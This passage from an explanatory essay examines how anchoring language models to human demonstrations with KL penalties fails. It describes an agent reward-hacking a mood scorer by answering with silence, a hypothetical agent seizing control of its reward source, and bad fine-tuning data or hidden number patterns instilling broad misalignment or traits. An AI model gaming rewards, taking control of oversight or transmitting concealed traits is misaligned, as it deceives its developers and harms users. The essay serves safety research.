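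This argument doesn't depend on the human's character, so hiring better people wouldn't change the conclusion. Collecting more data helps a little, because events that are both simple and unprecedented become rarer. They do so very slowly, though, because the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

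No computer can run every possible program, so nobody can build this imitator. The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The theorem is also alarming only if getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be if the agent could do so only by seizing control of whatever provides the reward. The authors reply to the first objection that their imitator is a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make us wary of models that get closer to it. That is a reasonable ground for concern, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in any existing system.

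### An agent with a KL budget

The same paper includes an experiment in which the agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral, a pretrained language model, wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small program that rates the mood of a text gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more cheerful replies. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. The researchers limited the agent's departure from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation, rather than penalizing it at a fixed rate. They had found a fixed rate hard to set, because once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward swamped the penalty.

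The agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to produce an empty line from the student, which the program rated as neutral and scored 0.5. The first few empty lines used most of the agent's budget. After that, more empty lines were the natural continuation of the conversation, so they used almost none of it. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the same number of tokens.

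A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved further than that from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned from. They also had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations, and it rated plain Mixtral above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

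When the researchers made conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, silences were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. A developer tracking divergence per token would see it fall and might conclude that the agent had become more human. This matters for agents that work for hours, because a small allowance per action adds up to a large total budget that the agent could use on a single change in behavior.

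The test was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. Mixtral imitates text in general rather than a vetted team, and a rude silence is a mild harm. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't confirm one step of the theory, that the highest-scoring behaviour is simple because it scores highest. But they showed an agent using its budget to switch to a simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would hardly ever choose.

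### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and his co-authors propose a different kind of imitator as the anchor. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of them. Those probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator stops and a person chooses the action instead.

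Suppose two hypotheses remain, equally plausible, about how a careful writer would respond to a difficult request:

| | Answers | Declines | Does something harmful | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 0 | |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 65% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Cautious imitator (lowest) | 60% | 30% | 0 | 10% |

If the set of hypotheses includes the true description of the human, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. An agent that stays within some KL budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human, which staying close to the ordinary imitator couldn't guarantee. The set includes the true description with high probability if the developer keeps enough hypotheses in it. But more hypotheses also disagree more, so the imitator asks for help more often.

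This approach requires someone trustworthy to be available while the system runs. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two other researchers limits how often the imitator queries that person. If one cubes the probability of a query at each step and adds up the cubes over all time, the total is finite. Queries must therefore become rare, but there can still be many. For instance, a probability of one over the square root of the number of steps satisfies the theorem and leads to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. In the worst case, the imitator might not choose any actions early on.

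Nobody yet knows how to compute even a good approximation of this imitator for a language model. The authors mention that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same hypothesis. They also accept that limiting a system to what its demonstrators would do may make it less capable. The guarantee also depends on the demonstrators being safe. If contractors sometimes recommend boiling green beans, a perfectly cautious imitator can recommend it too.

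### How firmly did the penalty hold InstructGPT?

Ouyang and colleagues set the strength of InstructGPT's KL penalty, β, at 0.02. For an answer to become 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a change of 10 nats, it needs 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 more reward. They trained the reward model so that the gap between two scores equals the log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a preference of 55 to 45. A slight preference among labelers was therefore enough to offset the penalty for moving this far from the reference model, which was trained on the writers' demonstrations.

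That describes the best policy under the objective, which InstructGPT surely didn't reach. Training covered 256,000 answers, so a habit that appeared once in 22,000 answers would have come up only about a dozen times, and an unusual answer to one particular prompt probably never would have. The penalty did make a difference. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with one 100 times as strong. The best values for the penalty were around 0.01 and 0.02.

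According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI trained a separate reference model for reinforcement learning, with two passes over the demonstrations and 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. It chose the learning rate by how well the model predicted unseen demonstrations and pretraining text. The other SFT model was trained for sixteen passes and selected by reward score. That selection didn't affect the reference model, which in that respect copied the labelers' writing more faithfully. But OpenAI also deliberately trained the reference model to imitate internet text.

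OpenAI tried replacing this anchor with GPT-3, which had not learned from any labelers, and got similar results. The experiment tested whether a stronger penalty, used instead of the pretraining term, would stop the models from getting worse at standard tests. It didn't with either anchor. With GPT-3 as the anchor and the smallest model, even 100 times the usual penalty failed to restore the scores. Nobody counted harmful answers under the two anchors, so the results don't show whether an anchor trained on demonstrations makes the final model safer.

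The paper's toxicity results come closer to the point. OpenAI asked models to complete sentences in a biased and offensive way and had an automatic scorer rate the text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). These are the averages for the largest models:

| Model | Toxicity when asked for offensive text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.285 |
| SFT model | 0.256 |
| After reinforcement learning, without the pretraining term | 0.427 |
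| Default InstructGPT | 0.400 |

The demonstrations made the model slightly less likely to produce offensive text, but reinforcement learning then made it much more likely to. The labelers who ranked outputs were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward model may have rewarded this change. The SFT model's low score may also understate its tendency to produce such text, because labelers found its completions the least natural, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that some were very short or garbled. Still, the KL penalty didn't preserve whatever restraint the writers had passed on.

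### Bad demonstrations that affect unrelated behaviour

Bad demonstrations can make a model misbehave even on questions unrelated to the ones demonstrated. Betley and co-authors discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about things that had nothing to do with programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

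*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of control data. One contained secure answers to the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The second control is more interesting because the code was identical and only the apparent motive differed. The model seems to have generalised less from the flaw itself than from what it implied about someone who would insert it without telling the user.

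Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted the responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Whatever the subject, models trained on wrong answers gave such responses, and models trained on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of these responses than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

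A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found misalignment rates between 17 and 35 per cent across several models and subjects, and again found very little misalignment after training on good answers.

Wang and his co-authors offer an explanation. A pretrained model was trained on text by and about all sorts of people, including malicious ones, and can write in any of their voices. If it is then trained to predict thousands of harmful answers, the easiest adjustment may be to write more like a malicious person in general. Using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable components, they found one that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them misbehave less.

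### How much bad data does it take?

Those models learned from nothing but bad answers, which no real set of demonstrations resembles. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, did something similar with GPT-4o at five proportions in four subjects, again with 6,000 examples per run. (Their first author is Jian Ouyang, not the Long Ouyang of InstructGPT.)

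| Study | Subject | Share of bad answers at which broad misbehaviour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Health, subtly wrong | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Code | 75% |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Health, finance and law | Above 75% |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Code | At none of the shares tested |

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* warns in its conclusion that just 10 per cent bad data causes a dramatic loss of safety, but its own results contradict this. They suggest that a large share of the answers has to be bad before safety falls that far. Two of the paper's three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and so benefits from the warning.

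In a set the size of InstructGPT's, 5 per cent bad data would be about 640 demonstrations, a share well below any threshold in the table. But the thresholds only show the share at which misbehaviour became visible on a few dozen questions. With 5 per cent bad data, the tests still found nothing, but the component that Wang and his co-authors had linked to malicious characters was already clearly more active. They also point out that shares below 25 per cent aren't necessarily safe, because researchers studying deliberate tampering have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

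The bad answers in these experiments also differed from a contractor's because a model wrote them on instructions to be wrong, while most contractors who make mistakes are trying to answer correctly. Wang and his co-authors tested flawed data that people had written, including 6,000 insecure functions from public software and 5,039 poor answers to maths questions. Training on them produced only slightly more misbehaviour than training on good human-written data, and not consistently. After the researchers excluded models whose answers had become incoherent, the rate of misbehaviour was below 1 per cent for every dataset. The component for malicious characters barely responded.

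This is the most reassuring evidence for anyone who relies on contractors. An honest mistake about green beans will probably teach the model to repeat that mistake without making it malicious. The researchers don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could have this wider effect, so deliberate sabotage by a contractor could still make the model malicious.

Their tests also included a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI keeps for internal use and which already misbehaved in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on human-written data, even harmless data, as much as tripled its misalignment score, mostly through more of the same misbehaviour. A model may therefore not inherit its writers' good conduct if it already has faults that their examples don't address.

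### Recovery, and what standard tests miss

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and his co-authors took the model trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and retrained it on about 140 secure ones, in 35 small batches. Misbehaviour fell to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, cutting misbehaviour to 0.5 per cent, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't quite returned to normal even after 180 batches.

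*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an even faster recovery, within 40 good examples, after which another attempt to misalign the model failed. It describes the phenomenon as brittle and superficial, but finds that recovery depended strongly on which data the researchers used. If most demonstrations are good, as they presumably are in a supervised project, these results suggest that the good ones will usually outweigh the bad ones.

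However, good examples may override bad ones only on the questions that testers tend to ask. Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad data with good, or trained on good data afterwards, and the models then looked normal on the usual questions. But the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad examples in subject or format, even when only 5 per cent of the mixture was bad. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour on such prompts had fallen to 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for the original model.

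For most purposes 0.41 per cent is small, and the researchers describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. In the quantilizer argument, though, a $q$ of 0.01 turns it into a bound of 41 per cent on prompts of that kind. It is also hard to detect, because a tester would need about 730 answers to prompts of that kind to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one bad answer. Someone who has read the demonstrations and knows that one group was bad can choose those prompts deliberately. That is a good reason to keep records of who wrote what, and under which guidelines, even after removing the bad demonstrations.

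### Traits hidden in harmless text

All these effects begin with answers that a competent reader could recognize as bad. Cloud and co-authors (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through text that shows no recognizable sign of it, which they called subliminal learning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, such as a fondness for an animal or a tendency to misbehave. The teacher then writes material unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to it. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left. As a control, they train another student on numbers written by a model without the trait. When the researchers ask both students for their favourite animal, the teacher's student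 names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which follows the same procedure, the students learn from 10,000 samples and then answer 50 questions about their preferences. Much of the signal can lie in how often certain numbers appear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn in the same proportions as the first numbers in those lists. In three versions of a very small model, this kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect. A reviewer reading the lists would not notice that a few numbers were slightly too common. Testing the student for the teacher's known traits may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often also increase.

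Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, a developer who fine-tunes the whole model may face little risk from it.

Human writers shouldn't be able to pass on traits in this way, because they have no base model and the student picks up the trait only if it shares one with the teacher, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The risk arises when a model with the same base as the student writes some of the demonstrations, either because the developer assigns it the work or because a contractor secretly pastes in answers from the developer's chatbot. In either case, a reviewer could read every answer, find each one correct and harmless, and still approve data that carry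 the trait. A developer could avoid this by taking model-written answers only from a model with a different base, although the student would still copy any visible faults in them.
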